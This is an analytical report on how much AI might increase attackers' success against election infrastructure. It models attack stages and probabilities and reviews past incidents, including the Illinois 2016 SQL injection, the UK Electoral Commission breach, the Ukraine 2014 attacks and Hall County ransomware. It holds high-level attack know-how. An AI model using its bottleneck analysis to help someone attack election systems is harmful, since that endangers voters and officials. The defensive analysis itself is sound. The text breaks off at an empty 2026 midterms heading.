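# Measuring AI uplift for attacks on election infrastructure from the record of past incidents

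## Election infrastructure, attack stages and AI uplift

In computer security, AI uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would achieve without it. Election officials want to know how large it is because people have long attacked election systems, and AI models have now become good at breaking into computer systems. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on a live election, so the evidence has to be indirect. One method is to examine past attacks, find the points where the attackers stopped or failed, and ask whether AI would have helped them get further.

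### What counts as election infrastructure

Election infrastructure is the set of systems and places that officials use to register voters, take and count votes, and report results. The official American definition dates from January 2017, when Jeh Johnson, the head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), declared election infrastructure part of the country's critical infrastructure. He did this to make it a lasting priority for federal cybersecurity help, as he explained in *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* quotes the definition, which covers both physical sites and information technology. The physical sites are storage facilities, polling places and central vote-counting locations. The information technology includes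 voter registration databases, voting machines, and the systems that officials use to manage an election and to "report and display results".

The DHS definition of election infrastructure excludes campaigns and parties. When DHS counted the states that Russian operators had targeted in 2016, it left out attacks on parties and other political organisations. *Hacking Elections*, Grotto and Narayan's history of threats to American elections, treats campaign organisations as one component of the infrastructure, so under its definition the theft of the Democratic National Committee's emails in 2016 was an attack on election infrastructure. The DHS definition suits a study of voting and counting better, since stealing a campaign's emails does not interfere with either.

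An electoral authority is the public body that runs an election. It may be a national commission, a state office or a county clerk, and in the United States several levels of government share the work. *Securing U.S. Elections* (Hodgson, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method from the research organisation RAND for ranking election risks. It lists five components of election infrastructure: voter registration, pollbooks, voting machines, tabulation equipment and official websites. It also notes that who controls each component depends on the state.

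An attacker who gets into one of these does not automatically get into the others, and the consequences differ considerably. The voter registration database, the official list of eligible voters, often has a direct or indirect connection to the internet, partly because people register and update their details online. According to the National Academies' *Securing the Vote* (2018), a report by an expert committee on American elections, an intruder could use stolen records for identity theft or to request absentee ballots, or alter records to drop valid voters or add illegitimate ones. A voter who is wrongly missing from the list can usually still cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count once they confirm that the person was eligible. The committee thought that officials would probably notice an attack that forced many people to vote this way, but that it could still cause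 long lines, and that an attacker who targeted areas leaning towards one party could affect the result.

Votes are counted on different equipment from the voter databases, and tampering with that equipment could change who wins. Christopher Krebs, then a senior DHS official, told senators in 2018 that voter databases and vote tabulation were both still among the top vulnerabilities, but that tabulation was much harder to attack.

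The website that shows tallies on election night is another separate system, and its numbers are unofficial. Officials in one state that Russian operators probed in 2016 told the Senate committee that a successful break-in could have let the intruders manipulate this display, but they believed they would have caught any inconsistency quickly. The legal result comes later from the canvass, in which officials examine and verify the returns before certifying them. A false display can mislead the public for a while, but it does not change the legal result.

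### Paper records, backups and audits

A voter-verifiable paper record is a ballot that the voter can read and check before casting it. Most American voters mark one by hand. Others use a ballot-marking device, which prints a summary of the voter's choices on paper to check before the sheet goes into the counting machine (Votebeat, 2025). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) estimated in February 2026 that 96% of that year's voters would have such a record (69% hand-marked, 27% from ballot-marking devices) and that 4% would vote on paperless machines. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2% for paperless machines, but that is a share of jurisdictions, which vary enormously in size, rather than of voters.

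A recount on a paperless machine is close to worthless as a security check. The Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out that such a recount would run the same faulty software and produce the same results, because the only primary record of the votes is in the machine's memory. With paper ballots, officials can do a post-election audit, which checks the machine counts against the ballots.

The risk-limiting audit is the most rigorous form of audit in regular use. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the reported outcome is strong enough. The chance that a wrong outcome escapes detection and correction must be below a limit fixed in advance, such as 5%. The audit may grow into a full hand count if the contest is close or the reported outcome is wrong. According to the National Academies, a few hundred ballots can be enough for an election with tens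 of millions when the margin is comfortable.

The guarantee holds only if officials keep the ballots secure from receipt until the audit ends, the auditors' software is independent of the software that produced the first count, and enough voters have checked their ballots. The Bipartisan Policy Center counts 49 states with some kind of post-election audit, a category that includes more than hand recounts of a sample. Audits let officials discover tampering and often correct the result, but they do not prevent it.

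Registration systems have simpler safeguards. Poll workers check voters in against a pollbook, a copy of the registration list, and 39.9% of American jurisdictions used electronic pollbooks in 2024. The traditional backup is a paper printout, which works less well where people can register on election day or vote at any polling place, since a printed list at one polling place cannot show who has already voted at another.

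### From seven stages to five

Security analysts usually describe an attack as a sequence of steps. A well-known version is the Cyberattack Chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin developed and which Google DeepMind researchers have since applied to AI. As Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) present it in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, it has seven stages:

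1. Reconnaissance: studying the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing a malicious program or file.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
4. Exploitation: using a weakness to gain access.
5. Installation: securing a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: directing the foothold from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: doing whatever the attacker came to do.

This list of stages is more detailed than most public accounts of election attacks can support. Officials may disclose that someone got in and copied records but say little about how the intruder prepared the tools or controlled them afterwards. The list also ends too early for elections. A five-stage version deals with both problems.

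| Stage | Seven-stage equivalent | What it means for an election system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Learning which systems an electoral authority runs |
| Entry | Weaponization, delivery, exploitation | Getting into a first account, website or computer |
| Movement inside the network | Installation, command and control | Staying in, and reaching the system that matters |
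| Action on the system | Actions on objectives | Copying, altering or blocking data |
| Effect on the election | None | Harm to voting, counting or the accepted result that survives backups, paper records and audits |

The middle stages match only roughly, because the seven-stage chain has no separate stage for moving from one computer to the next. The three verbs in the fourth row correspond to three properties that Grotto and Narayan say a hacker undermines: confidentiality (only authorised people can see the data), integrity (the data is accurate and complete) and availability (people can use the system when they need it). Not every attack passes through all five stages. Someone who floods a public website with traffic, a denial-of-service attack, never has to enter it, and an insider with legitimate access starts at a later stage.

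In an ordinary data theft the attacker is finished after the fourth stage. Someone attacking an election must still overcome the provisional ballots, printed lists, paper ballots and audits that officials use to keep a compromised computer from causing a wrong or failed election. In 2016, Russian operators gained access to election systems in two states, but the Senate committee saw no evidence that any vote was changed. CISA (2022), the federal cybersecurity agency, stated jointly with the FBI that neither had any reports of cyber activity ever preventing a registered voter from voting or compromising a ballot. The 2016 intrusions succeeded if "success" means a break-in, but may have failed if it means harm to the election. Hodgson and colleagues make a similar distinction, rating the likelihood that an attack succeeds separately from its scale and from how badly it would impede officials.

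The phrase "accepted result" in the fifth stage is awkward because some attackers do not care who wins. The National Academies committee observed that an attacker who wants only to undermine confidence may just need to disable electronic pollbooks or leave traces of tampering, and that even a failed attempt could cast doubt on a result if officials lacked good ways to detect attacks and recover from them. Such doubt belongs in the fifth stage if it persists after the audit. It is much harder to observe than a changed tally, and the chance of causing it may be very different.

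### Bottlenecks, baselines and two kinds of uplift

A bottleneck is a stage that is hard enough for the attacker to limit how often whole attacks succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly describe a stage with "significant hurdles", and they add a numerical test that counts a stage as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources the attack requires. That threshold is low enough that if seven stages took equal resources, each would take about 14% and all seven would qualify. A stage can also take many resources without being likely to fail, since an attacker may spend months on a step that is nearly certain to work, or put little effort into one that almost always fails. For elections, the chance of failure is the more useful measure, because the last stage may take few resources and still fail nearly every time.

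Measuring uplift also requires a baseline, which is the attacker's success, cost or speed without AI. The baseline depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service that already gets into most of the networks it tries has little room to improve at entry, while a lone amateur has a lot. The same model therefore gives different attackers different uplift, and an uplift figure without a stated baseline is hard to interpret.

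Capability uplift means that attackers can do something they could not do before. Throughput uplift means that they can do more of the same, faster or more cheaply. Rodriguez and colleagues use both terms, and use the first to cover cases where AI lets more people launch sophisticated attacks. The distinction is not sharp, because a task that would have taken an amateur ten years was possible only in a formal sense, but the two kinds of uplift affect different parts of the calculation.

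### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an attacker's chances at the five stages are 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured them. The attack works only if every stage does, so its overall chance is the product:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000675

That is about one success in 1,500 attempts. Suppose the attacker gets perfect help at one stage, so that its probability rises to 1 while the others stay the same. The overall chance of success is then multiplied by one divided by that stage's old probability, which is the largest increase that help at that stage can give.

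| Stage | Invented chance | Largest possible gain from help at this stage | Overall chance after perfect help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | 0.9 | 1.1 times | 0.00075 |
| Entry | 0.3 | 3.3 times | 0.00225 |
| Movement inside the network | 0.5 | 2 times | 0.00135 |
| Action on the system | 0.5 | 2 times | 0.00135 |
| Effect on the election | 0.01 | 100 times | 0.0675 |

Flawless reconnaissance by an AI model would hardly change this attacker's chance of success. Even perfect help at all of the first four stages would raise the overall chance only to 0.01, a gain of about 15 times, because 99 attacks in 100 would still fail at the last stage. The 100 in the last row is an upper limit, not a forecast. Skill at breaking into networks is of little use against a hand count of paper ballots, so there is no particular reason to expect AI to come near that limit.

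AI can increase the risk to elections without making the last stage easier, because it can increase the number of attempts. The expected number of successful attacks is the overall chance of success multiplied by the number of attempts. In the example, 100 attempts give 0.0675 expected successes. If AI lets the same people launch 1,000 attempts, the expected number rises to 0.675 and the chance of at least one success rises from about 6.5% to about 49%, even though every stage is as hard as before. The number of break-ins that never affect an election rises too. On average, 6.75 out of 100 attempts get as far as copying, altering or blocking data, compared with 67.5 out of 1,000. Officials have to investigate and explain each break-in they find.

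The example assumes that AI help at one stage doesn't change the chance of success at the others, which is unlikely to hold in real attacks. If AI helps unskilled people break in, they may do worse at later stages than the experts who used to be the only ones to get that far, and the true gain from easier entry would then be smaller than 3.3 times. The expected total grows tenfold only if the extra 900 targets are as vulnerable as the first 100, and the 49% figure assumes that one attack's outcome doesn't affect the next. A warning after the first break-in can put other electoral authorities on guard, which lowers the attacker's chances. Shared equipment has the opposite effect. A former deputy director of the FBI told the Senate committee that a small number of companies had 90% of the American market for voting machines, so a weakness in one place may well exist in many.

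## Case reports: break-ins at voter databases and election offices

The probabilities in the worked example were invented, but investigators have published enough about a handful of real break-ins to establish roughly how far the attackers got, how officials noticed them and what followed. The cases from before 2023 can serve as a baseline because attackers then had little or no help from AI models.

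### Russian scanning in 2016

Between about June and September 2016, Russian operators scanned the websites of American state governments. Scanning means sending automated requests to a system to find out what runs on it and whether it has known weaknesses, so it belongs to the reconnaissance stage. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the operators seemed to be mapping networks so they could return later and carry out an operation.

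The number of states known to be affected grew as officials learned more. On 18 August the FBI sent the states a list of internet addresses linked to a break-in in Illinois. DHS and an information-sharing centre for state governments then asked the states to search their logs for those addresses. The replies and data from network sensors identified 20 more states, bringing the total to the 21 that a DHS official reported to the committee in June 2017. DHS relied almost entirely on states to report scanning, so a state that kept poor logs or searched them carelessly might have been missed. DHS could find no political pattern in the 21 states, and it later judged that the scanning had probably covered all 50. Daniel had reached the same view by late August 2016, reasoning that the Russians were thorough and would have tried every state.

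In most states the operators only scanned. In State 12 (the committee replaced most state names with numbers) the scan lasted less than a second. In a few states they also tried to get in by SQL injection, a technique for making a web page run the attacker's commands on the database behind it. One IP address tried this 1,500 times on State 10's website, and the state's firewall blocked the attack after a day. State 6 had more such attempts than any other state, and all of them failed. Officials in State 15 said the attackers never got past the state's four layers of security.

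It's hard to tell from these accounts how often a defence stopped someone. Officials in State 9 compared the operators to a car thief who cases a parking lot and leaves, and said they did not know why the thief hadn't gone in. Some states were also unaware of what had happened. In State 17, IT staff received a warning but nobody shared it within the state government, and election officials reported nothing suspicious, although DHS had found scanning of an election-related site.

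### Illinois, and a failed attempt in Vermont

In Illinois, the attackers reached the state's voter registration database on 23 June 2016 through an SQL injection on the online registration website. Steve Sandvoss, the executive director of the State Board of Elections, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that staff missed the attack at first because it involved so little traffic. On 12 July, 19 days after the entry, staff noticed spikes in the data flowing across the database server, caused by rapid, repeated queries through the page where people check the status of their applications. They took the website and the database offline the next day and had both fully working again on 28 July. The attackers kept hitting the board's IP addresses five times a second until 12 August, when they abruptly stopped.

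By then the intruders had accessed up to 200,000 voter records and copied an unknown number of them. The records included names, addresses, dates of birth, partial social security numbers, and driver's licence or state identification numbers. The database held records on 14 million registered voters, so the intruders accessed at most about 1.4% of it.

The website the attackers exploited was connected to the database they wanted, so after entry they had little need to move around inside the network. They reached the fourth of the five stages, action on the system, by copying data. They could also have changed or deleted it, but the committee knew of no evidence that they did, and why they held back is still unknown.

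The evidence that nobody altered the records is decent but incomplete. The committee did not analyse the Illinois server logs itself, and it had limited information on how thoroughly states had examined their registration databases. States did not report a rise in voters who turned up on election day but could not vote, or an unusual number of provisional ballots. Large-scale tampering with the lists would probably have caused both, but a few altered records could have gone unnoticed.

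Two years later, attackers tried to exploit the same type of weakness in Vermont's online registration system and failed. On 24 August 2018, security staff detected seven SQL injection attempts, one attempt to plant hostile code in a web page, and one attempted denial-of-service attack. DHS did not attribute these attempts to any foreign government. It said the wider activity it saw that year used common tactics, available to governments and others, and had limited success.

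Attackers made a handful of attempts in Vermont and 1,500 in State 10, and none succeeded. Repeating this kind of attack helps only if the website has the flaw it exploits, so an attacker with more capacity would do better to try more websites than to make more attempts on one.

### County networks and stolen passwords

"State 2" is the other state where Russian operators gained access to election systems in 2016. The government blacked out much of the Senate Intelligence Committee report's section on this state, including most of its account of how the operators got in. The rest is mainly a timeline of the FBI's dealings with four counties. The operators scanned County A. In County B, the IT administrator contacted the FBI on 4 October 2016 about a possible intrusion, which included a connection to a server used for poll worker classes. The FBI also suspected break-ins at Counties C and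 D. None of the systems the operators entered in Illinois or State 2 had any role in counting votes.

In June 2017 DHS warned State 2's counties of a possible intrusion. The warning was part of a wider notice to 122 organisations that an intelligence report had identified as victims of spearphishing, emails written to trick a particular recipient into opening a harmful file or giving up a password. The figure roughly indicates how widely the attackers tried this method, but not how many recipients were deceived or how many of the attacks had any further effect.

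State 2's officials rejected this account, telling the committee's staff in December 2017 that no one had ever attacked their systems. The two sides may have been talking about different systems, since each county in State 2 buys and runs its own. As of June 2018, none of the four counties had accepted the security help that DHS offered.

A break-in in State 4 the same year turned out to have no definitive tie to Russia. In April 2016 a county employee opened an infected email attachment, and the attacker stole the employee's login details, which later appeared online. In June someone used them to get into the state's election systems. According to a federal intelligence summary, the intruder viewed the statewide voter registration database and could have modified one county's data. State officials disagreed, saying that the intruder had logged in to a workstation connected to election systems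 but would have needed further passwords to reach the database. If the federal summary is right, the intruder got as far as Illinois's attackers did, but by the state's account the attack stopped at movement inside the network. The state shut its registration system for about eight days to contain the intrusion. DHS and the FBI eventually judged it to be criminal activity, so ordinary criminals may have got nearly as far into a voter database in 2016 as a foreign intelligence service did.

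### The UK Electoral Commission, 2021 to 2022

The longest intrusion of these cases was at the UK's Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and regulates political finance. Most of the technical detail comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which formally reprimanded the commission in 2024. The ICO's *Reprimand* divides the intruders' activity into three clusters.

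The first cluster began on 24 August 2021, when an attacker exploited known flaws in the commission's email server and left behind a tool for getting back in. A second attacker exploited the same flaws on 3 October, but the commission's defences caught and deleted the tool. The third cluster came to light on 28 October, when an employee reported that the server was sending spam. A scan found malicious software, and the commission shut the server down, cleaned it and restarted it. A new scan suggested the problem had gone.

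The first attacker's tool was still on the server, and someone used it again in June and August 2022. The commission had told the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, about the spam, and the NCSC had strongly recommended a wider investigation by an accredited company. But the commission treated the incident as isolated, and because it was about to move its systems to the cloud, it did little more to the old servers.

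Staff discovered the intruders in October 2022 during an upgrade of the password system, according to the BBC's *It's taken three years to recover from China hack, election watchdog says*. The ICO's case summary, *The Electoral Commission* (2024), gives the period of access as 24 August 2021 to 27 October 2022. That is 429 days, 364 of them after the employee's report about spam.

The ICO found two main causes, and neither involved a previously unknown weakness. The first was that the commission had no adequate system for installing security updates. The software maker had released fixes for the flaws in April and May 2021 (ICO, 2024), so the commission had about three months to install the last of them before the first break-in. The second was weak passwords. Investigators quickly cracked the passwords of 178 active accounts because they were identical or similar to the ones the service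 desk had originally issued. One account the intruders compromised still had its original password. The commission also confirmed to the BBC that it had failed a basic government-backed security audit around the time of the break-in (*Electoral Commission failed basic security test before hack*).

The commission's head of digital, Andrew Simpson, nevertheless called the breach "sophisticated" in Computer Weekly's *From breach to resilience*. The attackers may well have been highly capable, but the ICO's findings suggest that they did not need to be. This matters for estimating uplift because attackers can be much more skilled than their attack required.

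The intruders had access to the commission's emails and to the names and addresses of about 40 million people. The names and addresses were in copies of the electoral registers, which covered everyone registered between 2014 and 2022 except people who had registered anonymously, according to Ceredigion County Council's *Electoral Commission Cyber-attack* (2023). The commission kept the copies for research and for checking political donations, so altering them would not have stopped anyone from voting. When the commission disclosed the breach in August 2023, its chief executive said it could not know conclusively which files the intruders had opened, according to The Irish News' *Elections watchdog apologises after hack left voters details exposed* (2023). Two years later, the commission still did not know what they had taken.

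In March 2024 the UK government announced in *UK holds China state-affiliated organisations and individuals responsible for malicious cyber activity* that the NCSC thought it highly likely that a Chinese state-affiliated entity had compromised the commission. It also announced sanctions on a company and two people, but for a separate campaign against members of Parliament. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the think tank RUSI, complained in its *Western governments struggle to coordinate response to Chinese hacking* (2024) that the government had conflated the two. China's embassy denied the accusation. At least two different attackers had been on the server, and the government did not explain which of the ICO's three clusters it was attributing to China.

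The government concluded that the breach had no impact on electoral processes or voter registration. Six by-elections took place while the intruders had access, and there is no evidence that the intruders affected any of them. The commission's then chief executive, Shaun McNally, told Public Sector Executive that British elections are so dispersed, and rely so much on paper, that they would be very hard to influence by cyberattack. But his successor, Vijay Rangarajan, told the BBC that the intruders could have caused major disruption by installing malicious software or hampering the commission's communications during an election.

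### The District of Columbia, 2023

On 5 October 2023 the District of Columbia's election board learned that a hacking group was claiming to have taken 600,000 lines of American voter data, some of it from the District. According to the DC Board of Elections (2023), the intruders got in through a web server belonging to DataNet Systems, the company that hosted the board's website, and did not break into the board's own databases. DataNet Systems (2023) reported that it found unusual activity on its network that same day, and that the access came through a program used to advise voters. Neither organization has said publicly what the weakness was or when the break-in happened, so we can't tell how long the intruders went unnoticed.

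The board took its website down and began an investigation with federal agencies. On 16 October it announced that the stolen data contained fewer than 4,000 voter records, dating from 2019 to 2022. But on 20 October DataNet told the board that the server also held a copy of the entire voter roll, with partial social security numbers, driver's licence numbers and dates of birth. DataNet could not establish whether anyone had opened that file. In December the board emailed about 400,000 registered voters whose data might have been involved (DC Board of Elections, *DCBOE Shares Update on Email Outreach to Voters*, 2023). In March 2024 it was still trying to work out what, if anything, the intruders had accessed.

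In Congress, the Committee on House Administration (2024) was more definite, stating as fact in a letter to the board that the intruders had copied the voter roll. It also criticised the delay in warning voters. DataNet had identified the affected people on 20 November but did not tell them until 22 December. The committee asked whether the board had confirmed that nobody had changed its records. Changing them would have required access to the live database, and the board had found no direct compromise of its internal systems. Editing the copy on DataNet's server would presumably not have affected who could vote.

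The attackers certainly reached the fourth stage by copying data, but the number of people affected could be from under 4,000 to about 400,000. Online registration stayed open throughout.

### Arizona's candidate portal, 2025

On 23 June 2025 attackers got into a server at the Arizona Secretary of State's office through the portal where candidates upload information about themselves. They replaced candidates' photographs with a picture of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic of Iran. The portal supplied photographs to the state's election results website, so the picture appeared there too, three weeks before a special congressional primary. Votebeat first reported the attack in July.

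The office detected the intrusion the same day, according to Arizona PBS's *Adrian Fontes on hacking of website, cybersecurity measures* (2025), and took the portal offline for a week. The office called the attack very sophisticated, although the entry point was an older access system. Officials told CyberScoop that they had fixed the weakness but have not described it in detail.

*Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026), the official account by the Arizona Secretary of State's Office, reports that the attackers did not compromise voter registration data or ballot tabulation systems, and that the office verified they had not tried to reach sensitive information. If so, they completed the fourth stage on a minor system and made no attempt on the important ones, so the case provides little evidence about how well those were protected. In the same document, the office asks the federal government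 for $32 million and blames the state legislature and federal cuts for leaving it exposed, so it had reason to stress both the danger and its success in containing it.

Votebeat reported that state officials have "moderate confidence" that the Iranian government or its affiliates were responsible. The timing fits, since the attack began two days after the United States bombed Iran on 21 June. Stanton (2025), an Arizona congressman, pointed this out in a letter asking for a federal briefing. The same actors also tried to get into servers at other agencies, in Arizona and elsewhere.

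An attacker who wants to send a political message needs people to see it, unlike one who wants to copy a voter list. Because the altered photographs were visible, they were also easy to find and remove. There is no sign that they changed how anyone voted or how officials counted the votes. It is unknown whether they made anyone trust the results less.

### What the cases share and where they differ

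| Case | Way in | Time before officials noticed | Furthest point known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, 2016 | Flaw in the registration website | 19 days | Viewed and copied voter records |
| State 2 counties, 2016 | Not public | Not public | Connected to a server used for training poll workers |
| State 4, 2016 | Stolen password | Not public | Disputed: a workstation or the voter database |
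| Vermont, 2018 | None: all attempts failed | Detected as attempts | Stopped at entry |
| UK Electoral Commission, 2021–22 | Email server without security updates | 14 months | Had access to emails and copies of the registers |
| District of Columbia, 2023 | Web host's server | Unknown | Copied voter records |
| Arizona, 2025 | Older access system | Same day | Altered candidate photographs |

None of these attackers is known to have entered a system that counts votes. They got into internet-connected systems that held voter lists, emails or candidate profiles. No investigation found that a break-in had kept anyone from voting or changed a result, so there is no known success at the fifth stage.

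Where the cause is public, the attackers used ordinary weaknesses that did not take exceptional skill to exploit. The UK commission could have fixed its vulnerabilities with updates that were already available, and State 4's intruder used a password that an employee had exposed by opening an attachment. The public descriptions of the District of Columbia and Arizona weaknesses are too brief to judge.

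The cases provide little evidence about how attackers move inside a network. In Illinois, the District of Columbia and Arizona, the data that the attackers copied or changed was on the first system they entered or on one directly connected to it. State 4 is the only case where a barrier between systems may have stopped an attacker, and the federal and state accounts of that case conflict.

Several of the attackers revealed themselves. Illinois staff missed the quiet early phase and noticed the intrusion only when the queries became heavy. The District of Columbia's board learned of its breach because the hackers boasted about it. At the UK commission, the spam was an obvious warning, but a quieter attacker, whose tool survived the clean-up, stayed for another year. Officials in all three places could not establish exactly what the intruders had taken, even after they discovered the breaches.

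The attackers differed in identity and probably in motive. Investigators linked the Illinois and State 2 intrusions to Russian intelligence, at least one of the UK intruders to China, and the Arizona intruder to Iran. The State 4 intruder was apparently a criminal, and the District of Columbia intruder was a group that advertised the data it stole. Disruption had little to do with the number of records exposed. State 4 closed its registration system for eight days because of an intruder who may never have reached the database, and Illinois took 15 days to restore its registration system. The UK commission needed three years and more than £250,000 in grants to recover fully, but the by-elections went ahead as normal.

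## Case reports: blocked websites, locked files and false results displays

Most of the intruders described so far copied records. Other attackers want to stop an election service from working or make people disbelieve its results. They may flood a website with traffic, lock or delete the files an office depends on, or publish false figures.

Flooding a website with traffic takes less skill than breaking into one. A flood needs only a large number of machines sending traffic at once, and criminals rent out networks of hijacked computers. Almost anyone who can pay can therefore knock a weakly protected website offline for a while. Whether this does lasting harm depends on the timing, whether officials have another way to do the job, and how the public reacts. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* gives the example of a flood just before a voter registration deadline,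 which could make people miss it. This account does not fit the most serious case, the 2014 attack on Ukraine's electoral authority.

### Ukraine, May 2014

Ukraine held an early presidential election on 25 May 2014, three months after parliament removed Viktor Yanukovych from office and two months after Russia annexed Crimea. Polling stations counted paper ballots and wrote the totals on paper forms called protocols. District commissions then sent the figures to the Central Election Commission through a computer system called Vybory. An attack on Vybory could delay or distort the reporting of results, but the ballots and protocols would remain.

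The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine election narrowly avoided 'wanton destruction' from hackers* describes three attacks. The first came on 21 or 22 May (accounts differ), when a pro-Russian hacker group called CyberBerkut got into the commission's computers and deleted key files. The software for showing the count in real time did not work properly for nearly 20 hours. Staff restored the system from a backup, and officials said it was ready before election day. *Resilience of Ukraine Elections During Conflict (2014–2020)* (Anguelova, 2025) reports that the backup was offline, which would have protected it from anyone deleting files over the network.

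The second attack involved a false result. Ukrainian security officials said they had removed malicious software from the commission's computers 40 minutes before results were due to go live on television at 8 p.m. They said the software would have shown Dmytro Yarosh, leader of the ultra-nationalist Right Sector party, beating Petro Poroshenko by 37% to 29%. In fact, Poroshenko won with 54.7% and Yarosh got 0.7%. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, Russia's Channel One broadcast a screen with the false figures that evening, and the presenter said it had appeared on the commission's server. She then read out exit polls that put Poroshenko far ahead.

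It is still unclear whether the false result appeared on the commission's website. By one account, the attackers posted a picture there of Yarosh as the winner 12 minutes before the polls closed. Anguelova writes that the false data never appeared on the site. Joseph Kiniry, a specialist in internet voting security, told The Christian Science Monitor the following month that there was no solid proof of a virus carrying fake results. The broadcast certainly happened, but it doesn't prove there was a breach, because a television channel can show a fabricated screen without one.

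In the third attack, from about 1 to 3 a.m. on 26 May, junk traffic flooded the internet links that carried results from the districts. A security company, Arbor Networks, tied the flood to CyberBerkut. By 3 a.m., seven hours after the polls were due to close, the commission had processed less than 1% of the polling stations' protocols. Processing restarted within the next hour. The international observers' final report, OSCE/ODIHR's *Ukraine, Early Presidential Election, 25 May 2014* (2014), attributes the delay to a failure of the network between the districts and Vybory, together with the earlier attack on Vybory itself, rather than to the flood. The flood may, however, have caused the network failure.

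According to Euromaidan Press (2014), the head of the commission said that all the attacks had failed and the system was operating normally. The observers' findings contradict him. They heard of suspended work or data transfer problems at 86 of the 174 district commissions they reported from. The Ukrainian observer group OPORA (2014) likewise found that the system was unstable and that most districts entered their data very slowly.

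The districts had no common fallback. Some added up the votes by hand, some typed the figures into Vybory and sent screenshots to Kyiv, and others stopped work for a time. Overcrowded premises and exhausted staff added to the delays, so the attackers did not cause all of them. Every district still met the five-day deadline for submitting its results, and the commission announced the final result on 2 June.

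The commission also published the figures from each polling station, so candidates and observers could compare them with their own copies of the protocols. OSCE/ODIHR checked 345 of the roughly 29,000 protocols, and about 73% matched exactly. Most of the mismatches were in figures such as the number of ballots issued, and few were in the candidates' votes. This is decent evidence that the attacks delayed the count without changing it, though the sample was small.

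Armed groups did far more damage to the election than the hackers did. They prevented voting in 24 of the 34 election districts in Donetsk and Luhansk, so about 4.09 million people could not vote.

Peter Ordeshook, a political scientist, told The Christian Science Monitor that the attackers were trying to discredit the election more than to change its outcome. He thought the false result looked clumsy to outsiders because none of them would have believed it, but suited an audience that had heard Russian claims about Ukrainian ultra-nationalists. If he is right, the attackers did not need to fool the commission or most Ukrainians. It is not known how many people the broadcast persuaded.

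The break-in took skill. The attackers began studying the network in mid-March, more than two months before the vote, and obtained administrator-level access. They may also have had inside help. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian government-connected hacktivist group CyberBerkut breaches Ukraine's Election Commission*, Ukraine's security service concluded that one of the commission's administrators had planted the virus that let them in. Ukrainian officials also found malware from a group connected to Russian military intelligence.

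Before the parliamentary election that October, CyberBerkut announced that it had hindered the electronic vote count. The fact-checking site StopFake found that the claim was false and that the commission's website had stayed up. The commission's head acknowledged an attack on its servers but said it had failed.

### Hall County, Georgia, October 2020

On 7 October 2020, less than four weeks before a presidential election, Hall County in Georgia discovered ransomware on its network. The ransomware had disabled phones, email and various county services, and had spread to a map of voting precincts and a database that staff used to check signatures on absentee ballots. Route Fifty's *Georgia election system hit with ransomware* (2020) called it the first known case of ransomware hitting an American election system.

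The signature database was still offline on 23 October, so the outage lasted at least 16 days. Because of the pandemic, voters had already returned 13,703 absentee ballots, compared with 4,293 in the whole of the 2016 election, according to StateScoop's *Election-related system impacted by ransomware in Georgia county*. Staff checked most signatures against a state database that the ransomware had not reached. For the rest, they pulled out paper registration cards by hand, which was slower and caused a backlog. They had cleared the backlog by 23 October, and the county said nobody had lost the ability to vote.

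The attackers probably did not set out to disrupt the election. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Gabriel Sterling, who managed Georgia's voting system, said they "were just targeting anywhere where they could get in" and had never touched the state's systems. Ransomware gangs attack many organisations for money, and a county's election office often shares a network with other departments, so an attacker can disrupt election work without knowing or caring that an election is under way.

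The county initially said there was no evidence that the attackers had compromised any data, but by 30 October the DoppelPaymer gang had published stolen county data online (Paganini, 2020, *DoppelPaymer ransomware gang leaked Hall County, Georgia, voter info*). After news of the leak, the county maintained that the election process itself was uncompromised (AccessWDUN, 2020). That can be true despite the leak, since a gang can steal records without affecting how officials check or count ballots. But the attack was a data theft as well as an outage, and restoring the files did not undo the theft.

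An attack on Chenango County, New York, that same autumn may have affected some voters' ballot requests. SecurityWeek reported that the county's email was down for several days. A lost request may be worse than a slow signature check because officials may not know it existed, so the voter has to notice that no ballot has come.

### Romania, November 2024

Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the most votes in the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence documents about interference in the campaign and attacks on electoral systems. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

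In these documents, the domestic intelligence service, the SRI, counted more than 85,000 attempts to exploit weaknesses in the computer systems supporting the election. The attempts came from machines in more than 33 countries and continued through election day and the following night. The SRI also reported one break-in, on 19 November, at a server that held mapping data and was connected to both the internet and the electoral authority's internal network. Login details for election websites appeared on Russian-language criminal forums.

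The figure of 85,000 is a poor measure of the danger, because automated tools can make thousands of attempts quickly and one attacker may account for most of them. The SRI judged that the attacker had the resources of a state, but it based this on the scale and methods of the campaign and did not publish technical evidence that outsiders could check. The documents did not show that anyone had altered votes or voter records, or that the attacks had caused an outage.

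Romanians vote on paper, and the Constitutional Court ordered a recount on 28 November. It upheld the first-round result on 2 December, after the recount. The fallback for a corrupted count had therefore worked, or at least found nothing to correct. The court still annulled the election on 6 December, mainly because of the manipulation of voters through social media and undeclared campaign funding, which concern the campaign and not election infrastructure. The annulment is therefore not an example of a successful cyberattack on the count, although the same set of documents covered both the annulment and cyberattacks.

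### The American midterms, November 2026

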